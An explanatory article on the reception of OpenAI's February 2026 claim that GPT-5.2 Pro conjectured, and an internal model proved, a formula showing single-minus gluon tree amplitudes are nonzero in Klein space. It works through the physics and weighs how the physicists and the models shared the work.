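# The reception of GPT-5.2's gluon result as AI's first physics discovery

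## What did OpenAI announce, and what are gluon amplitudes?

On 13 February 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced a formula in theoretical particle physics in a post on its website, *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026). GPT-5.2 Pro, a publicly available language model, proposed the formula, and an unreleased internal OpenAI model proved it in a run of about 12 hours. The formula concerns gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and a pattern of their spins in which physicists had usually presumed that no interaction takes place, at least in the simplest approximation. *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, a preprint (a paper circulated before peer review) by Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026), gives the details.

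Four of the authors are academic physicists: Alfredo Guevara of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, Alexandru Lupsasca of Vanderbilt University and OpenAI, David Skinner of Cambridge University and Andrew Strominger of Harvard University. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president who leads the company's science programme, signed "on behalf of OpenAI". No model is on the author list. According to Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026), Lupsasca, a former graduate student of Strominger's, took leave from Vanderbilt to become the programme's first hire, then invited Strominger to OpenAI to try the internal model on a hard problem.

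OpenAI therefore employed two of the five authors, and one of them, Lupsasca, wrote the announcement. The post also quotes praise from two physicists who did not sign the preprint. Nima Arkani-Hamed works at the same institute as Guevara, and the authors thank him for discussions. Nathaniel Craig, of the University of California, Santa Barbara, was a visiting scientist at OpenAI by November 2026, when he wrote OpenAI's *A step toward defining the Standard Model on a lattice*, but that doesn't show what his position was in February. These ties don't affect whether the formula is correct, which anyone with the training can check, but they matter more for judging how the post describes the result.

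### Gluons, amplitudes and diagrams

Gluons bind quarks together inside protons and neutrons. They also act directly on one another, so two gluons can collide and turn into two, three or more gluons. Quantum mechanics gives only the probability of each outcome. Physicists get that probability by squaring a complex number called the scattering amplitude, as Lance Dixon explains in *Amplitudes*. The amplitude depends on the momenta and spins of all the particles involved, and if it is zero, the process does not happen. Experimenters at particle colliders need amplitudes because they have to know what familiar physics predicts before they can recognise anything new.

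Physicists usually calculate an amplitude with a method devised by Richard Feynman. They draw every way in which the incoming particles could become the outgoing ones, with a line for each particle and a junction wherever lines meet (for gluons, three or four lines can meet). Fixed rules turn each drawing, or Feynman diagram, into an algebraic expression, and the sum of these expressions is the amplitude. Diagrams without closed loops look like trees, and adding up only these gives the amplitude at "tree level", the first approximation. Diagrams with one loop supply the first correction and diagrams with two loops the second, but the 2026 formula covers only tree level.

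Even at tree level the method soon becomes unworkable. Brandhuber, Plefka and Travaglini (2022), in *The SAGEX Review on Scattering Amplitudes*, list how many diagrams it takes to describe two gluons turning into a given number of others:

| Gluons produced | Tree diagrams |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 25 |
| 4 | 220 |
| 5 | 2,485 |
| 6 | 34,300 |
| 7 | 559,405 |
| 8 | 10,525,900 |
| 9 | 224,449,225 |

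The formula for each diagram also gets longer with more particles. In *Scattering Amplitudes*, a textbook draft that the preprint cites, Elvang and Huang (2013) write that the middle steps of such calculations "explode in an inferno of indices", even when the starting point and final answer are compact.

Helicity is the orientation of a particle's spin relative to its direction of motion. The Quantum Insider's *AI Scientist Spots What Physicists Missed in Gluon Scattering* compares it to whether an American football spirals clockwise or counterclockwise as it flies. A gluon's helicity is either plus or minus, and all observers agree on which, because a gluon has no mass and moves at the speed of light, so no one can overtake it and see its helicity reversed. Physicists calculate a separate amplitude for each pattern of pluses and minuses. In a single-minus amplitude, one gluon has minus helicity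 and all the others have plus.

### The Parke–Taylor formula

People in this field care a great deal about short formulas, for a reason that goes back to 1986. Theorists were then preparing for the Superconducting Super Collider, an accelerator planned for Texas that never opened, and wanted the rates of known gluon processes as a background. Calculating the rate for two gluons turning into four already looked hopeless. In 1984, one group had written that such processes might not be evaluated "in the foreseeable future".

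Quanta Magazine's *A Jewel at the Heart of Quantum Physics* tells what happened next. Stephen Parke and Tomasz Taylor, at the Fermi National Accelerator Laboratory in Illinois, took the remark as a challenge and reduced the calculation from several billion terms to a formula nine pages long, which a supercomputer of the day could handle. Then they noticed a pattern in the amplitudes of other gluon processes and guessed an expression with a single term. The computer confirmed that it agreed with the nine pages. In modern notation, leaving out constant factors, their guess for any number n of gluons reads

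$$A_n=\frac{\langle ij\rangle^4}{\prod_{k=1}^{n}\langle k,k+1\rangle}$$

It applies when exactly two gluons, numbered i and j, have minus helicity and the rest have plus. The denominator is a product of angle brackets, one for each pair of neighbours: gluons 1 and 2, gluons 2 and 3, and so on up to gluon n, whose next neighbour is gluon 1 again. Each bracket is one number that depends on the momenta of two gluons. To find it, one splits the momentum of each massless particle into a product of two simpler objects with two components each, called spinors and written λ and λ̃. The bracket ⟨ab⟩ combines the λ of gluon a with the λ of gluon b:

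$$\langle ab\rangle=\lambda_a^1\lambda_b^2-\lambda_a^2\lambda_b^1$$

The bracket ⟨ij⟩ is zero exactly when one λ is a multiple of the other. For four gluons, where only the first two have negative helicity, the amplitude is ⟨12⟩⁴ divided by ⟨12⟩⟨23⟩⟨34⟩⟨41⟩. The formula for a hundred gluons has the same numerator and a hundred brackets in the denominator, but is still a single term.

The formula gives the amplitude for one fixed ordering of the gluons. The complete amplitude combines these pieces for different orderings, with factors for the gluons' "colour", the charge of the strong force. Fixing the order reduces the number of diagrams for six gluons from 220 to 38, according to *From Feynman diagrams to the amplituhedron* (De, Pavlov and colleagues, 2024). Parke and Taylor's single fraction replaced an expression that, for n gluons, Guevara, Lupsasca and their co-authors say would naively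 have around n! terms (n! is the product of all whole numbers up to n, so 720 for six gluons and more than 3.6 million for ten).

The Parke-Taylor formula was a conjecture until Frits Berends and Walter Giele proved it, as *A First Course on Twistors, Integrability and Gluon Scattering Amplitudes* (2010) recounts. The 2026 preprint checks its own formula using the Berends-Giele recursion, a step-by-step method for building large amplitudes out of smaller ones.

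A compact formula is partly a practical help, because large contributions from different diagrams can cancel one another, and a computer adding them numerically may make serious errors. But theorists mostly value short formulas as clues. 4gravitons' *The Parke-Taylor Amplitudes* (2013), an essay on a physicist's blog, says that a simplification of this kind almost always means there is a deeper principle nobody has understood yet. That proved true in this case. Later theorists found ways to construct amplitudes without Feynman diagrams. Skinner, who would later co-author the gluon preprint, told Quanta Magazine that using the diagrams was "like taking a Ming vase and smashing it on the floor". In 2013 Arkani-Hamed and Jaroslav Trnka described the amplituhedron, a geometric object whose volume gives the amplitudes of a simplified relative of the gluon theory.

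All this took decades, so a new short formula can deserve attention well before anyone knows what it is good for, and its importance is hard to judge within a few months.

### The amplitudes that were supposed to be zero

The Parke–Taylor formula covers amplitudes with two minus gluons. With fewer than two, the standard view has been that the amplitude is zero. De and colleagues give the usual rule, which adds up the gluons, counting each plus as +1 and each minus as −1. For n gluons, where n is more than three, the tree amplitude vanishes whenever the total is n − 2 or higher. The total is n if all the gluons are plus and n − 2 if one is minus, so the amplitude is zero in both cases. With two minuses the total is n − 4, and the Parke–Taylor formula applies. Their review includes computer code that checks the rule against the sum of Feynman diagrams for up to six gluons.

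The rule applies only when the momenta are not in any special alignment, a condition that summaries tend to omit. Guevara and colleagues found nonzero single-minus tree amplitudes in one such alignment, which they call the half-collinear regime. Arkani-Hamed says in his statement for OpenAI that he first encountered these "highly degenerate scattering processes" about fifteen years earlier.

### The headline and the abstract

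In OpenAI's headline, GPT-5.2 "derives a new result in theoretical physics", whereas in the preprint's abstract the authors write "we derive". They do not mention AI until the introduction, where they credit GPT-5.2 Pro with conjecturing the key formula, numbered 39, and the internal model with proving it. OpenAI's subtitle, in which GPT-5.2 "proposed a formula", is closer to this account. Proposing a formula from a pattern is much less than deriving it. The headline is easier to defend if "GPT-5.2" also covers the internal model, which OpenAI describes as a "scaffolded" version of GPT-5.2, meaning one with additional software to organise its work.

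OpenAI's post also sounds more like a claim about physical events than the paper's abstract does. It opens with a particle interaction that many physicists expected "would not occur" and that can arise "under specific conditions", which a reader could easily take to mean something that happens in a collider. The abstract makes a more limited claim. It says that single-minus tree amplitudes are "often presumed to vanish" but do not vanish for certain configurations "existing in Klein space or for complexified momenta". Klein space is a mathematical spacetime with two time directions and two space directions, whereas physical spacetime has one time direction and three space directions. Complexified momenta have components that are complex numbers, which no detector will record. OpenAI's post explains the special alignment carefully and calls it "not typical", but it doesn't mention Klein space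 or complex momenta.

"Would not occur" is also too strong because physicists already knew that single-minus amplitudes generally receive contributions from diagrams with loops, as the preprint notes. They expected only the tree-level part to be absent. The post partly corrects this by explaining tree level further down. The preprint is restrained about the rest as well, stating that the structural role of these amplitudes "remains to be understood" and that an even simpler expression may exist.

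### What people went on to dispute

Three disagreements followed, and they have tended to run together.

In OpenAI's post, Craig called the result "journal-level research advancing the frontiers of theoretical physics". Strominger, a co-author, told the Harvard Gazette that the specific findings would interest "the cognoscenti in some sub-field of theoretical physics". *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026), a roundup by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, called it "a genuinely new result" but left open how far the method generalises. Physicists have continued to work with the result. A follow-up preprint, *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026), extended the idea to gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity, and *Self-Dual Yang-Mills in AdS$_4$* (2026) derived the four-gluon amplitude in a different way.

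It is also unclear whether GPT-5.2 Pro created something or searched for a pattern. Strominger said that for a moment he felt he was working with "a creative person", but immediately added that this was "all psychological". Arkani-Hamed's praise suggests a search. He had long suspected that computers could automate the finding of simple formulas, and he hopes for a general-purpose tool that does it. The question is harder to settle because Parke and Taylor also guessed their formula from a pattern, and physicists have admired them for it ever since.

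The boldest claim came from Lupsasca, who told the Harvard Gazette that this was "the first significant discovery in theoretical physics" done by an AI. Whether it was depends on which earlier computer-assisted results count as discoveries, and on how much of the work the physicists had done before GPT-5.2 Pro was given the problem.

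## What does the new formula say, and where does it hold?

Equation 39, which GPT-5.2 Pro conjectured, gives the amplitude for one minus-helicity gluon decaying into any number of plus-helicity gluons. Apart from factors common to all such decays, the amplitude is always +1, −1 or 0. The formula applies only when the gluons' momenta line up in a way that ordinary spacetime does not allow. The textbook argument that the amplitude is zero fails for this alignment.

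### The textbook argument

Each gluon enters a Feynman diagram with a polarisation vector, four numbers that describe its spin state. The amplitude is a plain number, so in every term each polarisation vector must form a dot product with a momentum or another polarisation vector. A tree diagram for n gluons has at most n − 2 junctions where three lines meet. Each of these contributes one momentum, and junctions of four lines contribute none. With n polarisation vectors and at most n − 2 momenta, at least two polarisation vectors must pair with each other.

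If all the dot products between polarisation vectors were zero, the whole amplitude would therefore be zero. Physicists can arrange this for a single-minus amplitude, because polarisation vectors are not unique. One builds them with an arbitrary "reference spinor" r, and the final amplitude comes out the same for every permissible choice. Up to a constant, the vector of a plus gluon j is

$$\varepsilon_j^+=\frac{r\,\tilde\lambda_j}{\langle rj\rangle}$$

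The dot product of two plus gluons' vectors contains ⟨rr⟩, which is zero because the bracket of any spinor with itself is zero. The dot product of a plus gluon's vector with that of the minus gluon, here gluon 1, contains ⟨r1⟩. Setting r equal to λ₁ makes this zero too, so the amplitude vanishes. With two minus gluons, r would have to match two different spinors, so the argument fails and the Parke–Taylor amplitudes do not vanish.

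In a 2011 review, Dixon reaches the same conclusion another way, deriving the zero from supersymmetry, a symmetry between particles of different spin. Gluons on their own don't have this symmetry, but it still constrains their amplitudes at tree level.

### Where it breaks down

When r equals λ₁, the denominator of each plus gluon's vector becomes ⟨1j⟩. If that bracket is zero, the vector is infinite and the argument fails. In the half-collinear regime, ⟨ij⟩ = 0 for all pairs, so this happens for every plus gluon. Krys, who used the textbook result throughout a doctorate on amplitudes, writes in *On theoretical physics, AI and human creativity* that any specialist could follow this reasoning, but admits never thinking to question that result.

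The failure removes only the proof that the amplitude is zero. The amplitude could still be zero for some other reason, so someone has to calculate it. The supersymmetry argument must have the same gap, because Brandhuber, Pichini and colleagues later fitted the nonzero amplitudes into a fully supersymmetric theory and checked that they respect its symmetries for any number of gluons (*$\mathcal{N}=4$ single-minus superamplitudes and dual superconformal symmetry*, 2026).

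### Why ordinary spacetime does not allow it

The square bracket [ij] combines the λ̃ of two gluons, just as ⟨ij⟩ combines their λ. The product ⟨ij⟩[ij] is twice the dot product of the two momenta. When both brackets are zero, the gluons travel in exactly the same direction and are called collinear. The half-collinear regime gets its name because ⟨ij⟩ is zero but [ij] generally isn't.

For real momenta in ordinary spacetime, λ̃ is the complex conjugate of λ, up to a sign, so the two brackets can only vanish together. In Klein space, λ and λ̃ are real and independent, so one bracket can vanish without the other. Klein space has two time directions and two space directions, so the dot product of (a, b, c, d) with itself is a² + b² − c² − d². The momenta (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1) both have zero length, as massless particles must, and their dot product with each other is also zero, even though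 they point in different directions. In ordinary spacetime, two real massless momenta with zero dot product must be parallel.

The new claim concerns four or more gluons, since the three-gluon case was already known. When three massless gluons conserve momentum, every dot product between their momenta is zero. *Missing Corner in the Sky* (2022) explains that in ordinary spacetime both sets of spinors must then line up, which leaves no amplitude for gluons with nonzero energy, while in Klein space only one set has to. Brandhuber and colleagues note that a standard recursion builds all the usual tree amplitudes from these three-gluon amplitudes, even though no such three-gluon process can take place in ordinary spacetime.

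### Zero except on a thin slice

Even in Klein space the amplitude is zero for almost all momenta. In a convenient frame of reference, the full expression is

$$\mathcal{A}_n=i^{\,2-n}\,A_{1\cdots n}\;\delta(\langle12\rangle)\,\delta(\langle13\rangle)\cdots\delta(\langle1n\rangle)\;\delta^2(\tilde\lambda_1+\cdots+\tilde\lambda_n)$$

Here δ(x) is the delta function, an infinitely narrow spike at x = 0 with a fixed area. The amplitude is "supported" on the half-collinear regime, meaning that it is zero everywhere else, however close. The factor A with the subscript 1⋯n is the "stripped amplitude", and Equation 39 gives only this factor. A stripped amplitude of 1 therefore does not mean that the decay is certain, or even that it has an ordinary probability.

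The expression for n gluons has n + 1 delta functions. Four of them appear in any amplitude because energy and momentum are conserved. The other n − 3 are further conditions that the gluons have to satisfy, so there are none for three gluons, one for four and seven for ten.

The delta functions come from the internal lines of the diagrams. Each contributes a factor 1/p², where p is the momentum flowing through it, and strictly one should write 1/(p² + iε), with a tiny imaginary number added. Physicists usually drop the iε at tree level because p² is not zero. But in the half-collinear regime p² is zero on every internal line at once. An identity in an appendix of the preprint shows what happens then:

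$$\delta(ux+vy)\left(\frac{u}{y+i\varepsilon}+\frac{v}{x+i\varepsilon}\right)=\frac{\mathrm{sg}(u)+\mathrm{sg}(v)}{2i}\;\delta(x)\,\delta(y)$$

The function sg is +1 for positive numbers, −1 for negative numbers, and 0 for zero. The preprint scales its delta functions to have area 2π. One can think of the two fractions on the left as two diagrams, with x and y as the values of p² and the delta function as momentum conservation. If neither x nor y is zero, the iε doesn't matter and the fractions add up to (ux + vy)/(xy). The delta function forces the numerator to be zero, so the diagrams cancel, which is the textbook result. If x and y are both zero, a spike remains, and its size depends only on the signs of u and v.

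Brandhuber and colleagues stress that all tree amplitudes in Klein space have such spikes, not just single-minus ones. In the Parke–Taylor amplitudes, an ordinary formula accompanies the spikes and people usually ignore them, but a single-minus amplitude consists only of spikes.

They also qualify the preprint's abstract, which mentions complexified momenta alongside Klein space. They write that if one treats the amplitude as an ordinary function of complex momenta, the old statement that it is zero "holds literally". The spikes appear only when one restricts the momenta to real values and keeps the iε. This doesn't contradict the abstract outright, since half-collinear configurations exist for complex momenta, but it makes Klein space the safer setting for stating the result.

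### The recursion and the long expressions

Guevara and colleagues calculated the stripped amplitude by adapting the Berends–Giele recursion, which is equivalent to adding up all the tree diagrams. They kept the iε throughout. In the half-collinear regime, everything in the recursion reduces to signs of square brackets. The sign of [12] is written sg₁₂. When a label groups several gluons together, their λ̃ are added first, so sg with the label 1,23 is the sign of [12] + [13].

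The main ingredients are two products, V and V̄, which one calculates for an ordered list of gluons. For each place where the list can be cut in two, V̄ has one factor:

$$\bar V_{1\cdots k}=\prod_{j=1}^{k-1}\mathrm{sg}_{j,j+1}\;\Theta\!\left(\frac{[1\cdots j,\;j{+}1\cdots k]}{[j,\;j{+}1]}\right)$$

The step function Θ is 1 for a positive argument and 0 for a negative one. Each factor compares the signs of two brackets, one between the two gluons next to the cut and the other between everything on the left and everything on the right. V̄ is nonzero only if the two brackets have the same sign at every cut. V is the same product with a minus sign inside Θ, so it is nonzero only if they have opposite signs at every cut.

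The amplitude for n gluons is a sum over every way of splitting gluons 1 to n − 1 into consecutive blocks. Each term is V̄ − V for the list of blocks, multiplied by a "preamplitude" for each block. The preamplitude is 1 for a single gluon, and for a longer block it comes from the values of V for smaller pieces.

With three gluons the answer is just sg₁₂. With four, blocks of two gluons contribute nothing and only V̄ − V for the list 1, 2, 3 remains. Momentum conservation turns the bracket of 1 with 2 + 3 into [41], and the bracket of 1 + 2 with 3 into [34]. The step functions then combine into

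$$A_{1234}=\tfrac12\left(\mathrm{sg}_{12}\,\mathrm{sg}_{34}+\mathrm{sg}_{23}\,\mathrm{sg}_{41}\right)$$

which is Equation 30 in the preprint.

From five gluons on, the expressions include signs of sums such as [12] + [13], and the six-gluon expression has 32 terms. OpenAI says that the physicists worked out the cases up to six by hand and that the complexity grows "superexponentially" with the number of gluons. The preprint follows the six-gluon expression with the remark "Clearly a more concise formula is needed!"

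### Region R1 and Equation 39

The concise formula requires one more restriction. Once all the λ spinors point the same way, the λ̃ spinors carry the remaining information. Each is an arrow in a plane, which one can write as

$$\tilde\lambda_i=w_i\,(1,\,z_i),\qquad [ij]=w_iw_j\,(z_i-z_j)$$

Here w plays the role of an energy and z that of a direction. Region R1 contains the configurations in which, in some frame of reference, w₁ is negative and all the other w's are positive. This describes gluon 1 coming in and the others going out. The definition requires only that such a frame exist, because Klein space has two times and observers there can disagree about which gluons are incoming. In the picture with arrows, the condition is that some straight line through the origin separates arrow 1 from all the others.

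In region R1 the long expressions for three to six gluons shrink to products:

$$\begin{aligned}
A_{123}&=\tfrac12(\mathrm{sg}_{12}+\mathrm{sg}_{23})\\
A_{1234}&=\tfrac14(\mathrm{sg}_{12}+\mathrm{sg}_{23})(\mathrm{sg}_{34}+\mathrm{sg}_{41})\\
A_{12345}&=\tfrac18(\mathrm{sg}_{12}+\mathrm{sg}_{23})(\mathrm{sg}_{34}+\mathrm{sg}_{1,23})(\mathrm{sg}_{45}+\mathrm{sg}_{51})\\
A_{123456}&=\tfrac1{16}(\mathrm{sg}_{12}+\mathrm{sg}_{23})(\mathrm{sg}_{34}+\mathrm{sg}_{1,23})(\mathrm{sg}_{45}+\mathrm{sg}_{1,234})(\mathrm{sg}_{56}+\mathrm{sg}_{61})
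\end{aligned}$$

These are Equations 35 to 38. Each extra gluon adds one bracketed factor and another factor of ½. Momentum conservation allows one to write the last sign in each line differently (sg₄₁ is the same as sg with the label 1,23), and then all four lines follow one rule. Equation 39 extends it to any n:

$$A_{1\cdots n}\Big|_{R_1}=\frac{1}{2^{\,n-2}}\prod_{m=2}^{n-1}\left(\mathrm{sg}_{m,m+1}+\mathrm{sg}_{1,2\cdots m}\right)$$

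If no bracket is zero, each factor, including its ½, is +1 when both signs are plus, −1 when both are minus and 0 when they differ. The product is therefore +1, −1 or 0.

### Four gluons with numbers

The simplest interesting case is one gluon decaying into three. Let the outgoing gluons have equal weights, w₂ = w₃ = w₄ = 1, and let their z values be 0, 1 and 3 in some order. Momentum conservation requires the w's to add up to zero, so w₁ = −3, and z₁ to be the average of the other three, 4/3. The formula applies to one fixed colour ordering, so it matters which gluon has which z.

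| z₂, z₃, z₄ | [12] | [23] | [34] | [41] | Equation 39 | Equation 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 3 | −4 | −1 | −2 | −5 | ¼(−1−1)(−1−1) = +1 | ½(1+1) = +1 |
| 0, 3, 1 | −4 | −3 | +2 | +1 | ¼(−1−1)(1+1) = −1 | ½(−1−1) = −1 |
| 1, 0, 3 | −1 | +1 | −3 | −5 | ¼(1−1)(−1−1) = 0 | ½(1−1) = 0 |

The short and long expressions agree in all three cases.

One can also read the answer off the list of z values without calculating any brackets. In the first row, z rises from 0 to 1 across a cut after gluon 2, and the average z rises from 0 on the left of the cut to 2 on the right. Because both rise, the factor is −1. If both fell, it would be +1. Cutting after gluon 3 gives another −1, so the product is +1. In the third row, z falls from 1 to 0 across the first cut, but the average rises from 1 to 1.5. Because they move in opposite directions, the amplitude is zero. The same rule works for any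 number of outgoing gluons if one weights each average by the w's.

As the momenta change, the amplitude stays constant between jumps, which happen where one of the brackets changes sign. For example, if z₂ = 0 and z₃ = 3 are fixed and z₄ rises from 1, with gluon 1 adjusting, the amplitude is −1 until z₄ reaches 1.5, the average of the other two outgoing gluons' values. It then jumps to 0, and to +1 when z₄ passes 3. The Parke–Taylor fraction instead varies smoothly with the momenta at generic points.

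### The proof

A formula that fits the cases from three to six gluons could still fail at seven. The internal model found a three-step proof.

First, it shows that V is zero for any list of two or more consecutive outgoing gluons in region R1. In terms of z values, V is nonzero only if the step and the averages disagree at every cut. That cannot happen, because of an identity for the spread of weighted numbers:

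$$\sum_{\text{cuts}}(z_{j+1}-z_j)\,\frac{W_LW_R}{W_L+W_R}\,(Z_R-Z_L)=\sum_a w_a\,(z_a-\bar z)^2$$

Here W and Z are the total weight and weighted average on the left (L) or right (R) of a cut, and z̄ is the average of the whole list. The right side of the equation is positive unless all the z's are equal, so at least one term on the left side must be positive. At that cut, the step and the difference between the averages have the same sign. For z values of 0, 1 and 3, the cuts contribute 4/3 and 10/3, and both sides equal 14/3.

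Krys says this step was the part of the proof that was hard to follow. The preprint reduces it to a remark about a "weighted-variance identity" and describes the vanishing of V as a causality condition. *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* uses a version of the same argument, with branching trees in place of ordered lists.

The preamplitude of any block longer than one gluon comes from values of V, which are now all zero, so only the split into single gluons contributes to the recursion. Rotating the labels doesn't change the amplitude, so we can move gluon 1 to the end and apply the recursion to gluons 2 to n. This leaves V̄ − V for that list, and since V is zero, the amplitude is V̄.

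The last step is to rewrite V̄. By momentum conservation, the bracket of the gluons on the left of a cut with those on the right equals the bracket of gluon 1 with those on the left. Writing the step function as ½(1 + sg) then turns each factor into ½ times the sum of two signs, as in Equation 39.

The four-gluon case shows why region R1 is essential. With a little algebra one finds that the long expression minus the short one is

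$$\tfrac14\,(\mathrm{sg}_{12}-\mathrm{sg}_{23})(\mathrm{sg}_{34}-\mathrm{sg}_{41})$$

This is nonzero only if the signs disagree in both factors. The first step of the proof rules that out in region R1, but it can happen elsewhere. For example, let gluon 2 be the incoming one, with w₂ = −3 and z₂ = 1, and give gluons 1, 3 and 4 weight 1 and z values of 2, 3 and −2. The brackets [12], [23], [34] and [41] are then −3, +6, +5 and −4. The long form, Equation 30, gives −1 and the short form gives 0, so the two are not equivalent outside R1.

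### Outside region R1

In that example, Equation 39 still gives the right answer if one rotates the labels so that gluon 2 takes the place of gluon 1. The preprint extends the formula to the other gluons in the same way, giving a region R2 for gluon 2, R3 for gluon 3 and so on.

Equation 39 is enough for four gluons because, barring exact coincidences, four arrows that add up to zero always include one that a line through the origin can separate from the rest. Five arrows may not. If they point to the corners of a regular pentagon, they add up to zero, but no line through the origin has one on one side and four on the other. This remains true if the arrows change slightly, so there is a whole range of five-gluon configurations where Equation 39 does not apply, though the recursion still gives the amplitude.

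The preprint's notation depends on a choice of frame. Splitting a momentum into spinors λ and λ̃ leaves their relative scale open, and an expression such as [12] + [13] makes sense only once that scale is fixed. Brandhuber and colleagues rewrote the signs in a form that works in any frame. This let them show that the stripped amplitude has dual conformal symmetry, a hidden symmetry of a well-studied supersymmetric relative of the gluon theory. The new form does not enlarge the region where the short formula holds.

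### The checks

OpenAI reports an analytic check of the formula against the Berends–Giele recursion. This is the strongest check because it amounts to a comparison with the Feynman diagrams. The preprint also tests the formula against five general requirements that the stripped amplitudes must meet.

Rotating the labels should leave the amplitude unchanged. Equation 39 treats gluon 1 differently from the others, so it meets this requirement only together with the rotated versions for the other regions. Amplitudes with different colour orderings must also satisfy certain identities. A standard one for four gluons says that the amplitudes for one gluon's three possible positions in the ordering must add up to zero, because if that gluon had no colour, it could not interact with the rest. The worked example satisfies this identity. Its three rows are equivalent to those three positions, since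 reversing the order of four gluons doesn't change the amplitude, and their values of +1, −1 and 0 add up to zero.

The formula must also satisfy Weinberg's soft theorem. As the energy of one gluon approaches zero, the amplitude must become the amplitude without that gluon, multiplied by a known factor. Equation 39 shows this easily for the last gluon. Removing gluon 5 from the five-gluon formula removes the factor ½(sg₄₅ + sg₅₁) and leaves the four-gluon formula. The theorem also holds for the other outgoing gluons, though this takes more work to show. Gluon 1 is an exception because its momentum has to balance all the others, so its energy can't approach zero while the others keep theirs.

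Meeting these requirements makes it much less likely that the formula fit four cases by luck, though it would not have proved the formula. The requirements also gave the physicists a way to test the conjecture without relying on the internal model's proof.

*Self-Dual Yang-Mills in AdS$_4$*, a later paper by Strominger and three colleagues who were not on the preprint, starts from gluons in a curved spacetime and takes the limit in which the curvature disappears. For four gluons with generic momenta, two contributions cancel. In the half-collinear regime both become singular, and restoring the iε recovers the combination of signs in Equation 30, along with the delta functions. This supports the claim that the amplitude is nonzero, but it tests only the four-gluon expression, not the general formula.

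## Which steps were done by people and which by the models?

The physicists found the problem, worked out the cases with three to six gluons by hand and checked the result. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified those cases and guessed the formula for any number of gluons, and the internal model proved it. Accounts of the work agree on this but differ on how much help the physicists gave the models. OpenAI has not published the conversations, so most of the detail comes from the memory of Lupsasca, who works for the company. He gave his fullest account about two months after the events, in Latent Space's podcast interview *Doing Vibe Physics* (2026).

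### A year without a formula

By about early 2025, Strominger, Skinner and Guevara had realised that the textbook argument has a gap. In a footnote, Guevara and colleagues cite Edward Witten's earlier observation that single-minus tree amplitudes are concentrated at a single point in twistor space, an alternative mathematical setting for particle physics. Anthropic traces the key insight to Witten's work and to a paper by Roiban, Spradlin and Volovich, and does not credit the model with it.

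Krys later tested whether a model could have had the idea, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with web search switched off. Krys tried three versions of the question, three or four times each. When asked only whether the textbook argument has exceptions, the model showed no sign of heading towards the physicists' exception. It found the flaw only with a hint. In the most explicit version, Krys told it that the argument fails for certain momenta and asked which ones, and in what kind of spacetime. This was a small test of another company's model, but it suggests that much of the difficulty lay in suspecting that the argument had a flaw.

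The three physicists then looked for a counterpart to the Parke–Taylor formula. They had a general recursion, and Guevara, whom Lupsasca calls the "unsung hero" of the story, worked out the explicit expressions by hand for up to six gluons. Nobody had the expression for seven, so any guess at a general formula would have to start from four cases.

Lupsasca says the group was stumped for a year. They probably spent much less time than that working on the problem, since the Harvard Gazette reports that Strominger usually has three or four problems going at once. Strominger was unsure how stuck they were. "Maybe we'd have figured out a clever trick the next day," he told the newspaper, or maybe they would never have managed it.

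The group had already given Guevara's expression to ChatGPT in spring 2025, when, in Strominger's words, it "just fumbled". He called the latest model "a whole new ballgame". The models probably improved a good deal in between, but the two attempts are a poor comparison. Nobody has said which version of ChatGPT the group used in the spring, what they asked it or how long they persisted. The second time, they also had an OpenAI employee working with them.

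### Lupsasca's move to OpenAI

Early in 2025 Lupsasca thought ChatGPT was mainly good for proofreading grant proposals. He changed his mind when a friend's paid version solved an equation he was stuck on, which described the magnetic fields around pulsars (spinning, magnetised dead stars). It took 11 minutes and used an identity from an obscure Norwegian mathematics journal of the 1950s, though its answer contained a typo. The Gazette calls this version "ChatGPT-3", but Lupsasca says in the interview that the first model to help with his research was o3, a much later reasoning model.

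In June 2025 Lupsasca published a paper on symmetries of black holes, one of the calculations he was proudest of. A new OpenAI model then reproduced the result in under half an hour. In the interview, Lupsasca names the model as GPT-5, which came out in August. The Gazette also gives August as the release date but calls the model GPT-5.2 Pro. OpenAI presented GPT-5.2 on 11 December, in *Advancing science and math with GPT‑5.2* (2025). The physicists had therefore had GPT-5.2 Pro for a matter of weeks before it solved their problem, not the roughly five months that the Gazette's date implies.

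The black-hole test also shows how much can depend on the prompt. According to the written introduction to Latent Space's *Doing Vibe Physics*, GPT-5 found no answer on Lupsasca's first attempt. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, suggested giving it an easier textbook problem as a warm-up, and it solved that and then the real problem. Nobody has said whether the group warmed up GPT-5.2 Pro in the same way for the gluon problem.

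Lupsasca joined OpenAI in October. He planned to invite physicists, perhaps one a month, to try the models on problems they could not solve. He expected the first attempts to fail and to show OpenAI what to improve. Strominger was the first physicist he invited, which makes the result much stronger evidence than if OpenAI had tried fifty problems and announced one success. But Strominger chose the problem carefully. The group had failed to solve it but understood it well enough to state it clearly to a model.

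### The conversations with GPT-5.2 Pro

Strominger visited OpenAI in January 2026. Lupsasca says the group started on the problem the week before and solved it "before he even got off the plane". According to the preprint's acknowledgements, the authors completed the project at OpenAI. Both can be true if Lupsasca means the group had the formula before the visit and did the rest later, but no account gives a date for the proof.

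All four physicists took part, with many chats going at once. They first asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether it could simplify the five-gluon expression. Its reply was that in a special region, under an extra assumption, the sum of eight terms becomes a product of three. Lupsasca remembers that one of its replies described writing a Python program and running through about 5,000 possibilities. The physicists then gave it the six-gluon expression, and its 32 terms became a product of four.

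Next the physicists asked GPT-5.2 Pro to guess the formula for any number of gluons, which they had been trying to find for a year. It produced Equation 39 but could not prove it. The model usually took about 20 minutes to answer, and Lupsasca says the whole exchange took several rounds.

Lupsasca describes steady success, with each question leading to the next answer. He also says the work was "very experimental" and involved "a lot of exchange". Some of those chats probably went wrong, but he does not describe any that did.

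### Who proposed region R1?

The short formula depends on restricting the problem to region R1, where one gluon comes in and the others go out. OpenAI credits GPT-5.2 Pro with the simplified expressions, which hold only in that region, but neither OpenAI nor the preprint explains where the idea for the restriction came from. Lupsasca credits the model. When an interviewer asked whether the region was already known, he answered, "as far as I know, it put that together".

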